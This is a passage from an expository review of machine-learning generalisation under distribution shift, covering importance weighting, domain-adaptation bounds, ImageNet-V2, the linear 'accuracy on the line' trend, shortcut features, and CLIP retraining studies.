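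*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied the idea to training. Researchers often fit statistical models by maximising the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels. Shimodaira's method, now called importance weighting, multiplies each example's contribution to the log-likelihood by its weight, so that fitting on the old mix of inputs resembles fitting on the new one.

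Whether weighting helps depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*² and the model can only draw straight lines. The best line for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is *y* = *x* − 1/6, and the best line between 1 and 2 is *y* = 3*x* − 13/6. At *x* = 2, the first line predicts about 1.8, but the correct answer is 4. A line fitted to the first range would predict better on the second if training inputs near the second range got more weight. But if the model can represent the true relation, that relation is the best fit under any weighting, because it is the best answer at every input. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives this argument for maximum likelihood and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira. With enough data, a model that can represent the true relation therefore adapts to covariate shift without weights.

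(A large neural network is closer to the flexible case. If it fits every training example perfectly, its loss on each is zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. Weighting the examples therefore gives no reason to prefer a different solution.)

The weights are usually unknown. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) calls it naive to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. A domain classifier can estimate the weights without estimating either density. If it learns from equal amounts of training and test data and gives an input the probability *s* of coming from the test set, the input's weight is *s*/(1 − *s*). For type B, the correct *s* is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, which again gives a weight of 5. Any error in the classifier's probabilities carries over to the weights, and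 it affects the largest weights most because 1 − *s* is then close to zero.

Large weights also make the estimate imprecise. With 10,000 held-out examples from the training distribution, the weighted estimate of 22.5% has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.4 for an estimate from 10,000 labelled examples from the test distribution. If type B made up 0.1% of the training distribution, its weight would be 500, the 10,000 held-out examples would include about ten of type B, and the standard deviation would rise to about 10 points. If type B never occurred in training, its weight would be undefined (0.5/0), and there would be no examples to apply it to.

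### Inputs that never occur in training

Suppose 30% of the test inputs are of a type C that is absent from the training distribution, and A and B make up 35% each. Weighting gives the contribution of A and B to the test error as 0.35 × 5% + 0.35 × 40%, or 15.75 percentage points. Type C could add anything from 0 to 30 points.

No learning method can guarantee a low figure for C if the labels of C could be anything. Suppose there are two possible labels and two possible worlds. Each input of type A or B has the same label in both worlds, but each input of type C has opposite labels in the two worlds. The training data looks the same in both worlds, and so does any amount of unlabelled test data, so the method will produce the same classifier. For each input of type C, this classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on C in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%,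 so at least one of them is 50% or more. The best possible guarantee for C is 15 points of additional error, no better than tossing a coin for each input. This argument holds for any size of network and any amount of training data of types A and B.

The classifier might still be perfect on C in the actual world. The argument also relies on both worlds being possible. If we know that a relation is linear and the measurements are exact, two points between 0 and 1 determine its value at 1,000. Similarly, nobody seriously considers a world in which cartoon cats are labelled "dog". A network doesn't start with this knowledge, but its architecture and training may favour some rules over others, and the favoured rule may be the correct one. Experiments are needed to find out how often it is.

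In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data must assume to do well on the test distribution. They considered three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some classifier in the class has low error on both, and the labelling rule stays the same. They proved that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under the third assumption and only one of the other two. In the example of book and kitchen reviews, similarity is missing. Some classifier does well on both kinds of review, but the learner can't distinguish it from the one that goes wrong on "blender".

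Without a good common classifier, a learner can fail on the test data even when the divergence is small. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to a million and the test inputs are the odd ones. Even numbers are labelled positive if they are above 500,000, and odd numbers if they are below it. The same rule labels both sets, so this is a covariate shift. Suppose also that the learner can only choose a threshold and call everything above it positive. For this class of classifiers, the two sets of inputs are almost identical, with half the divergence equal to about two in a million. Yet the threshold that classifies every training number correctly misclassifies every test number.

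The same paper shows that importance weighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the data available to the learner. The A/B calculation avoids this problem because both types occur in training and the weights are known.

Even where learning is possible, it may take too much data. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target* that even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test task, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also show that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much easier to get than labels.

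### The size of the bounds in practice

The divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is a property of the distributions, so anyone who estimates it from samples has to allow for sampling error. Their full theorem adds

4 √[ (2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m* ],

where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The quantity *v* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In their experiments on Amazon reviews they used linear classifiers with 1,600 word features, for which *v* is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each category and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't be more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each category. Those are simple linear classifiers, and the VC dimension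 generally grows with the number of parameters. Zhao makes the same point about bounds of this type, which may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. They left out the sampling term, estimated the distance with a domain classifier, and checked whether the resulting curves had the right shape. They trained on reviews of other products and tested on reviews of clothing. The more distant product categories did lead to more errors, as the bound would suggest. For books and DVDs, however, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, which is more than the error of random guessing. The distance was therefore informative about which category would transfer better, but not about how well it would transfer. (All of these comparisons used the same representation of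 the text, unlike those of Ganin and colleagues.)

In the same setting, minimising the bound over mixtures of training data implies that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled reviews from the test category should ignore the other categories entirely, even if they offer unlimited data. Additional dissimilar data reduces the random error but not the error due to the difference between the categories. The exact threshold deserves little trust, because it comes from minimising an upper limit on the error and not the error itself, but in the experiments the advantage of dissimilar data also disappeared once there were enough reviews from the test category.

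These theorems set upper limits on error on the test distribution, and for deep networks those limits are often above 100%. A limit that high is consistent with any result, so it cannot be used to predict whether a network trained on photographs will fail on sketches. The theorems also do not predict the roughly linear relation that researchers have found in practice between accuracy on familiar test sets and accuracy on new ones.

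### Newer bounds

One way to get a tighter limit is to consider the particular classifier in use instead of every classifier in the class. If the labelling rule *g* is fixed, the increase in error is exactly

err_Q(*f*) − err_P(*f*) = Pr_Q[*f* ≠ *g*] − Pr_P[*f* ≠ *g*].

The rule *g* is unknown on the test data, but one can train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with *f* on the training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the test inputs. If the critic's rate of disagreement with *f* rises more from the training inputs to the test inputs than *g*'s does, the critic's rise is an upper limit on the increase in error. Rosenfeld and Garg developed this method in 2023. Mishra and Liu refined it by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing on test inputs that resemble the training data, where *f* has presumably learned the right answers.

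Mishra and Liu tested both versions mainly on image benchmarks, with an allowance for sampling error that should make the limit hold 99% of the time. When the critic worked from the outputs of ordinary networks, the original method's lower limit on accuracy differed from the true accuracy by 15.3 points on average and held in 98.9% of cases. The refined version differed by 11.9 points and held in 93.4%. Both limits are usable, unlike one of several hundred per cent. One of the older methods, which estimates accuracy from a network's confidence rather than giving a limit, differed by only 6.6 points but overestimated accuracy in about 71% of cases.

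The limits depend on assumptions that can fail. For networks trained to make the two domains look alike, the refined limit held in only 73.3% of cases. Mishra and Liu suggest that such training can discard information about the test domain, so the domains seem to overlap even when the classifier does badly. The method also assumes that λ is zero. If the two domains had identical inputs but flipped labels, the critic could not disagree with the classifier on the test inputs while agreeing with it on the training inputs. The method would then estimate almost no loss of accuracy, even though the classifier was wrong on every test input.

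*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a bound for training on several domains and testing on a new one, with no test data available beforehand. Some terms in the bound shrink as the number of training domains and the number of examples in each increase. Another term depends on the distance between the training and test domains, and Zheng concedes that it cannot be reduced while the test domain is unknown. If each prediction's error is counted as 0 or 1 and the domains share no inputs, this term is at least 2.35, which is more than the largest possible error, so the bound gives no guarantee.

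Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, prove a guarantee that does not use distances between individual domains. They assume that some classifier in the class has a reasonably low error, such as 30%, on every domain, and that the training domains are a random sample from a larger population of domains. Their learner chooses the classifier whose worst error on any training domain is lowest. With enough training domains, this classifier will very probably do almost as well on all but a small fraction of the population. The number of training domains required depends on how many domains the class can "shatter", meaning that for any way of dividing those domains into two groups, some classifier does well on every domain in one group and badly on every domain in the other. The number it can shatter is never much more than the VC dimension and can be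 far smaller.

The result allows good transfer to a domain very different from each of the training domains, because it applies the i.i.d. assumption to domains instead of examples. A classifier trained on a random sample of a country's hospitals would have a guarantee for most of the other hospitals in that country, however much the hospitals differed. The guarantee would not cover a hospital abroad, because the sample could never have included one.

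## How accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new test sets

The bounds are too loose to predict how well a given network will do on new data, but researchers can measure it. They collect a new test set, run many existing models on it, and compare each model's accuracy there with its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Several groups did this on a large scale between 2019 and 2022 and usually found that accuracy fell but the ranking of the models barely changed. More recent research has mostly looked at cases where the ranking does change.

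### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. Researchers had by then used both collections for almost ten years. The team tried to keep the collection process as close to the original as possible. For CIFAR-10, they took unused images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. For ImageNet, they repeated the original kind of search on the photo-sharing site Flickr, among photographs from a similar period. To copy the original cleaning, two of the researchers, both graduate students, stood in for the students who had labelled CIFAR-10, and workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk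 checked the ImageNet candidates under the original instructions. The new test sets have 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the ImageNet set is now called ImageNet-V2.

Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early deep network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress in the field.

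They split the change in measured error into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set, drawn from *P*, and *S*′ the new one, drawn from *Q*. Then

err_S − err_S′ = (err_S − err_P) + (err_P − err_Q) + (err_Q − err_S′).

The first bracket is what a model gains from years of researchers tuning their designs on the same test images. The middle bracket is the effect of distribution shift, and the last is random variation in which images were sampled for the new test set, which is at most about one point either way with 10,000 images. Separating tuning from shift requires comparing a series of models. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the oldest method lost 12.5. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to benefit from it. The fall therefore came mainly from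 a difference between the old and new distributions, despite the effort to avoid one.

The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model dropped to third place, the fourth moved up to first, and AlexNet was 64th on both test sets. A straight line summarised the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

on ImageNet, and 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points on CIFAR-10.

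### How much of the fall came from harder images

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, models got almost exactly their original ImageNet accuracy. They measured easiness by selection frequency, the fraction of crowd workers who agree that an image shows what its label says. They knew that selection frequency mattered and had matched it between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

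Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. They compare this to flipping rigged coins, which always land heads, and fair coins ten times each. About one in a thousand fair coins will land heads all ten times and so match the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips those fair coins will land heads only about half the time. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality filter and the raw Flickr photographs hadn't, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph.

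They also give a simple model of the size of the bias. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters α + 1 and β for ImageNet, and α and β for Flickr. With *n* workers per image, the matched set has the same selection frequencies as a mixture in which a share

*n* / (*n* + α + β)

has ImageNet's distribution and the rest has Flickr's. If α and β are both 2, ten workers leave 29% of the mixture with the unfiltered Flickr distribution, and forty workers leave 9%.

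Engstrom and colleagues then had forty workers judge each image. In the original measurements, the average selection frequency had been 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2. In the new ones, it was 85.2% and 80.7%, so the ImageNet-V2 images were harder. After correcting for this bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall remain unexplained.

The difference in selection frequency is by definition a distribution shift. But crowd workers, who had never seen any network's training set, also found the new images harder. Most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy is therefore weak evidence that networks fail on images *because* the images are unfamiliar. The remaining 3.6 points might be due to unfamiliarity, or to some other kind of difficulty that selection frequency doesn't measure.

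### The linear trend

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, and plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set against its in-distribution accuracy.

They also rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes must eventually stop fitting, while probit values have no ceiling. The results of Recht and colleagues show why the scaling helps. On CIFAR-10, their best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and their worst from 85.6% to 73.1%. In probit units, both dropped by about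 0.45, the best from 2.14 to 1.70 and the worst from 1.06 to 0.62. All seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary dropped by between 0.42 and 0.47. The best model's smaller drop in raw percentages doesn't mean that the shift affected it much less, because its error rate nearly tripled while the worst model's didn't quite double.

Miller and colleagues used R² to measure how well a straight line fitted the rescaled points. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

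| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures in the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
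| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

A model with equal accuracy on both test sets would be on the diagonal of the plot. The fitted lines are below the diagonal, and the vertical gap is the accuracy lost because of the shift. If the line slopes upwards and the points are close to it, the model with higher in-distribution accuracy nearly always has higher accuracy on the new data too. Someone with only the old test set could therefore pick the right model for the new data but still badly misjudge its error rate.

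The distance between training and test data may help explain how far the line is below the diagonal, but it doesn't explain why one model does better than another with the same training data. Accuracy on the new data can also improve without training data that resembles it more. When Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, larger subsets raised accuracy on both test sets, and the models stayed on the same line.

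*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend, which is that examples are about as probable under one distribution as under the other, and that a better model rarely gets an example wrong that a worse model gets right. The second condition matters most for whether models keep the same ranking. Suppose model *g* is right on every input that model *f* gets right, and on some others. Then *g* is at least as accurate as *f* under any distribution of those inputs, because the inputs *g* gets right include all those *f* gets right, however they are weighted. The ranking can only reverse if *f* is right on some inputs where *g* is wrong, and those inputs become common enough.

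### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data normally rises with accuracy on old data, a high score on the new data may only mean that the model is good in general. Researchers separate the two with effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus what the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy:

effective robustness(*f*) = acc_Q(*f*) − *L*(acc_P(*f*)),

where *L* is the line fitted to ordinary models. On a plot it is the vertical distance from the line to the model's point.

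For example, the ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues predicts that a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet will get about 57.5% on ImageNet-V2. If it gets 65%, its effective robustness is 7.5 points. A model that gets 82% on ImageNet and 71% on ImageNet-V2 is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is only 0.2 points because the line predicts 70.8%. CLIP is the best-known example of a model far above the line for ImageNet classifiers.

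Measured effective robustness depends on which models one fits the line to. Miller and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as models trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one. So pretraining on different data doesn't always give effective robustness.

In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which the test images change gradually, larger image classifiers lost less accuracy, but they were also more accurate on the unchanged images. After the researchers removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between model size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.36 in one family of classifiers. The whole benefit of size could therefore come from better in-distribution accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* made the same kind of correction for language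 models and found mixed results, so effective robustness on one shifted test set is a poor guide to effective robustness on another.

### Camelyon17 and inverse correlations

The linear trend failed badly on Camelyon17, one of the datasets that Miller and colleagues tested. Models classify small patches of tissue on microscope slides by whether they contain tumour. The training slides come from some hospitals and the shifted test slides from another, and the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level for two labels, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

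So a hospital that chose among these models by their in-distribution accuracy might get an excellent one or a useless one. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread a good deal but didn't eliminate it. (The type of shift also mattered on CIFAR-10: artificial fog left the trend intact, while random pixel noise didn't.)

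On a plot of new-hospital accuracy against accuracy on familiar data, these Camelyon17 models form a roughly vertical line. The training data doesn't determine which of several equally good solutions a network finds, and only some of those solutions work at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues looked for a downward slope, where models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found no such trade-off across many datasets.

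Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, using one to ten passes through the data and ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, changing the number of passes moved accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one in opposite directions. However, the differences in accuracy at the familiar hospitals were small, and some of the trends are visible only in an enlarged plot.

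The slope became obvious with a second set of models, for which the researchers trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features. These models covered a much wider range, and some had lower in-distribution accuracy but higher accuracy at the new hospital. The plots also had rising sections, as if accuracy at the new hospital improved up to a point and then declined as models fitted the familiar hospitals more closely.

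Their explanation for why others had missed this is convincing, because they could make the pattern disappear. When they kept only the models trained in the ordinary way for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and a vertical line appeared, as in the earlier study. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods. One was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the bird.

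These results show that the best model on familiar data is not always the best on new data. They don't show that inverse correlations are common, because Teney and colleagues were looking for them and used datasets that researchers choose for their problems with distribution shift.

### A shortcut worked through

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists several kinds found in earlier research: textures and backgrounds in images, rare words in text, and rules of thumb in medical data. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that is correlated with a certain illness. A model that relies on the marking could miss the illness at a hospital that doesn't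 use it.

The effect is easy to calculate for a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 are labelled "low" and images of 5 to 9 "high", but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time. Each image is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label (after any flipping) when red goes with "low" or green with "high". The colour matches the label for 90% of images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other half, but for only 10% of images in the test data.

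A classifier that uses only the shape of the digit is 75% accurate on both the training and test distributions. A classifier that uses only the colour is 85% accurate on the training distribution and 10% accurate at test. If the errors of colour and shape are independent, no combination of the two beats colour alone on the training distribution, because colour is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. A learner that minimises its error on the training distribution will therefore ignore shape.

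Now consider a range of models that follow the colour on a random fraction *t* of images and the shape on the rest. Their accuracies are

training distribution: 75 + 10*t*,

test distribution: 75 − 65*t*.

Test accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each extra point of in-distribution accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy on the training distribution gets 42.5% on the test data, and one with 85% gets 10%. This inverse correlation requires only a misleading feature that is slightly more reliable in training than the real one.

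If no labels are flipped, shape is right 100% of the time, and the accuracies become 100 − 15*t* on the training distribution and 100 − 90*t* at test. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy now do better at test, along a rising line. But a model with 97% accuracy on the training distribution still gets only 82% at test, because it uses colour on a fifth of the images. The rising line in this example shows only that the shortcut is less reliable than the real feature in the training data, so a rising line isn't evidence that models avoid shortcuts.

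The usual measures of distance would give little warning of the failure. In the version with flipped labels, colour and shape indicate the same label in 67.5% of training images and 30% of test images. If the digits themselves have the same distribution in both sets, the total variation distance between the inputs is 0.375. Accuracy falls by 75 points, twice that distance, which is possible because the relation between input and label also changes. Nearest-neighbour similarity would look even more reassuring, because every digit appears in both colours in the training data, so a red 7 in the test set closely resembles many training images. A measure of overall distance can easily underweight differences in the features that the model uses, which are the differences that matter.

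Real networks behave much like this. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that several training methods had high accuracy on coloured digits when the colour matched the label as usual and poor accuracy when the relation was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual relation didn't help much, but adding one with the relation mostly reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one. This may be because the reversed domain makes colour less reliable than shape, which predicts the label 75% of the time. Across domains where colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, colour is right 80% of the time on average. Replacing the 70% domain with a 20% one lowers that average to 63%, so shape becomes the better rule.

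HANS is a similar test for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first often follows from it, so a model can do well by counting shared words. HANS contains pairs where counting shared words fails, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Teney and colleagues cite a study by McCoy and colleagues in which copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random seeds, had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs but widely different accuracy on HANS. As with Camelyon17, accuracy on the ordinary test couldn't be used to identify the copies that did well on the new one.

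Changing the training data can weaken a shortcut. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tested this on Waterbirds, where an ordinary model was 57.3% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. Kumar proposes that a trained network classifies typical examples by a shared rule and fits the exceptions one by one, so a small change to the input flips its answer far more often on the exceptions. Using this sensitivity to find the exceptions and rebalance the training raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing used the true backgrounds. In theory, weighting makes no difference to a network that fits every training example perfectly, but here rebalancing made a large difference. This is decent evidence for the causal claim in this case, because the test stayed the same and only the emphasis in training changed.

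Large pretrained models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct, on growing numbers of images with misleading correlations. Both got better at images with misleading correlations that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which shows transfer. But both also got worse at images without misleading correlations, so some of the gain may have come from new shortcuts.

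### When the trend holds

In the early studies, in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on new data well, which is puzzling if models often rely on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the test sets. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the linear trend between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the trend. They argue that these benchmarks mostly don't change the shortcuts in a way that makes relying on them harmful, so a model that relies on them can still score well. They suggest looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

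*Accuracy on the wrong line*, a 2024 paper by Sanyal and colleagues, finds that noisy data together with nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task) can be enough to make the correlation negative. Noise had this effect in the digits example above, where flipping a quarter of the labels turned a rising line into a falling one. Sanyal and colleagues also report that larger datasets don't solve the problem and may make it worse, which qualifies the CIFAR-10 result that more data of the same kind moves models up the line.

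In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trend might hide failures even where it holds. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets, then used an optimisation method to search the shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 of them (77%) that the search found.

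A trend can reverse on most of the data and still hold overall if it is strong enough on the rest. Suppose each extra point of in-distribution accuracy goes with a loss of 0.2 points on the 77%. Overall accuracy will still rise if the same extra point goes with a gain of more than about 0.67 points on the other 23%.

Anyone who searches through enough subsets will find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The X-ray result held even when the two groups had different types of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method hadn't merely picked out difficult images. The X-ray subset also had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39% and 38%), so it wasn't just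 a selection of one label. The reversal therefore seems real, though it is harder to establish that shortcuts cause it. The best clue is that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

The subset where the relationship reversed varied greatly in size. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was about 6% of the test images. MIT EECS quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the new data. These percentages come from subsets with a correlation of about −0.3, which means that better models tend to do somewhat worse on them, but the best model isn't necessarily the worst.

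To find the images on which better models do worse, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also picked the test images furthest from the training images in CLIP's embedding space. Accuracy on these subsets usually correlated positively with accuracy on familiar data, and the method consistently missed the subsets with a negative correlation. So distance by a general measure of similarity doesn't identify the images on which better models do worse.

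*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a related failure for radar images. The researchers trained fifty models and measured, for each one, the share of test images whose activations in that model were close to those of training images. This share was significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of their datasets, where the correlation was at most 0.36. All fifty models were tested on the same data, so the result is about predicting which model will do best and doesn't show whether test sets closer to the training data are easier.

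Similarity did predict accuracy when researchers measured it along the feature that mattered. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) deals with data from several sources, where the link between an example's source and its label, described by a parameter α, can change. The researchers trained a classifier at α = −0.6 and tested it at many other values. Accuracy on the worst-performing group changed almost linearly with α and was generally higher when α was closer to its training value. In-distribution accuracy on the worst group was a poor predictor of accuracy on new test sets across five training runs, but the runs differed only in their random seed, so this is weak evidence. The researchers suggest estimating the linear relationship before deployment by testing a model at several values of α, which requires knowing in advance which link is likely to change.

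## Image models retrained with similar images removed

To test whether similar training data causes high accuracy, researchers removed images resembling the test images from CLIP's training data, retrained the network from scratch, and gave it the same test. Comparisons of finished models can't settle this question, because nobody changed the training data on purpose. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that similar images explain little of CLIP's success on drawings. An overlapping team, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), concluded in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that drawings in the training data explain most of it. The measurements behind these differing conclusions are compatible, because the teams removed different images.

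### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It has two networks, one that computes embeddings of images and one that computes embeddings of text. Training on captioned web images brings each image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify an image, one writes a caption for every possible class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

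Figures collected by Mayilvahanan and colleagues show why CLIP attracted so much attention. ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, gets 77.2% on ImageNet's validation set but only 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M gets 62.9% and 49.4% on the same two sets. CLIP is less accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs but far more accurate on sketches, so its effective robustness is high.

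ImageNet-Sketch is a good test of unfamiliar data for ResNet-101, since ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. But LAION-400M comes from the web, which contains many drawings. The same problem affects ImageNet-C, a popular test set of photographs with added noise, blur and compression errors. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these distortions and easily found images that had them. CLIP's high scores on such tests could therefore come from coping well with unfamiliar images or from training on the same kind of image.

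### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first examined how accuracy correlates with nearest-neighbour similarity. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose closest image in LAION-400M had a similarity of only 0.38. Accuracy rose with similarity, reaching as much as 69% for sketches with a near-duplicate in the training data. This correlation alone is weak evidence that similarity causes higher accuracy, because a clear, conventional drawing of a cat is probably easier to recognise than an odd one and probably has more lookalikes on the web.

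To save computing, the researchers started from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without its internal duplicates, on which CLIP does nearly as well. Before retraining CLIP, they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images in three ways: closest to the test set first, furthest first, or at random. Removing the closest images lowered accuracy much faster than removing the same number at random. Removing the furthest 100 million did no harm, and accuracy on sketches rose by 1.6 points. To check whether the closest images were simply better training material for any purpose, the researchers also tested the models on two sets of images of digits, which look nothing like ImageNet. Removing the images closest to the ImageNet tests sometimes improved accuracy on the digits. The test images and the amount of training data were the same in each comparison, so this is good evidence that similarity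 has a causal effect.

Removing 50 million images is a crude intervention, however, and many of those images were only loosely similar to the test set. The main experiment was more selective. It aimed to make LAION-200M no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is, while removing as little as possible:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
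2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to that sketch than the recorded value.
3. Add ImageNet's own training images to what remains, so that each sketch has exactly the same nearest-neighbour similarity to both training sets.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the result and test it on the sketches.

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a terrier has a similarity of 0.60. LAION images with similarities of 0.85 and 0.65 to that sketch must be removed, but one at 0.58 can stay, even if it is a sketch of a different dog.

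This procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, while accuracy on ImageNet's validation set barely changed (68.66% to 68.34%). According to the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, a model with that validation accuracy would get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over that line therefore fell from about 36 points to about 31, so the removed images accounted for roughly 15% of it.

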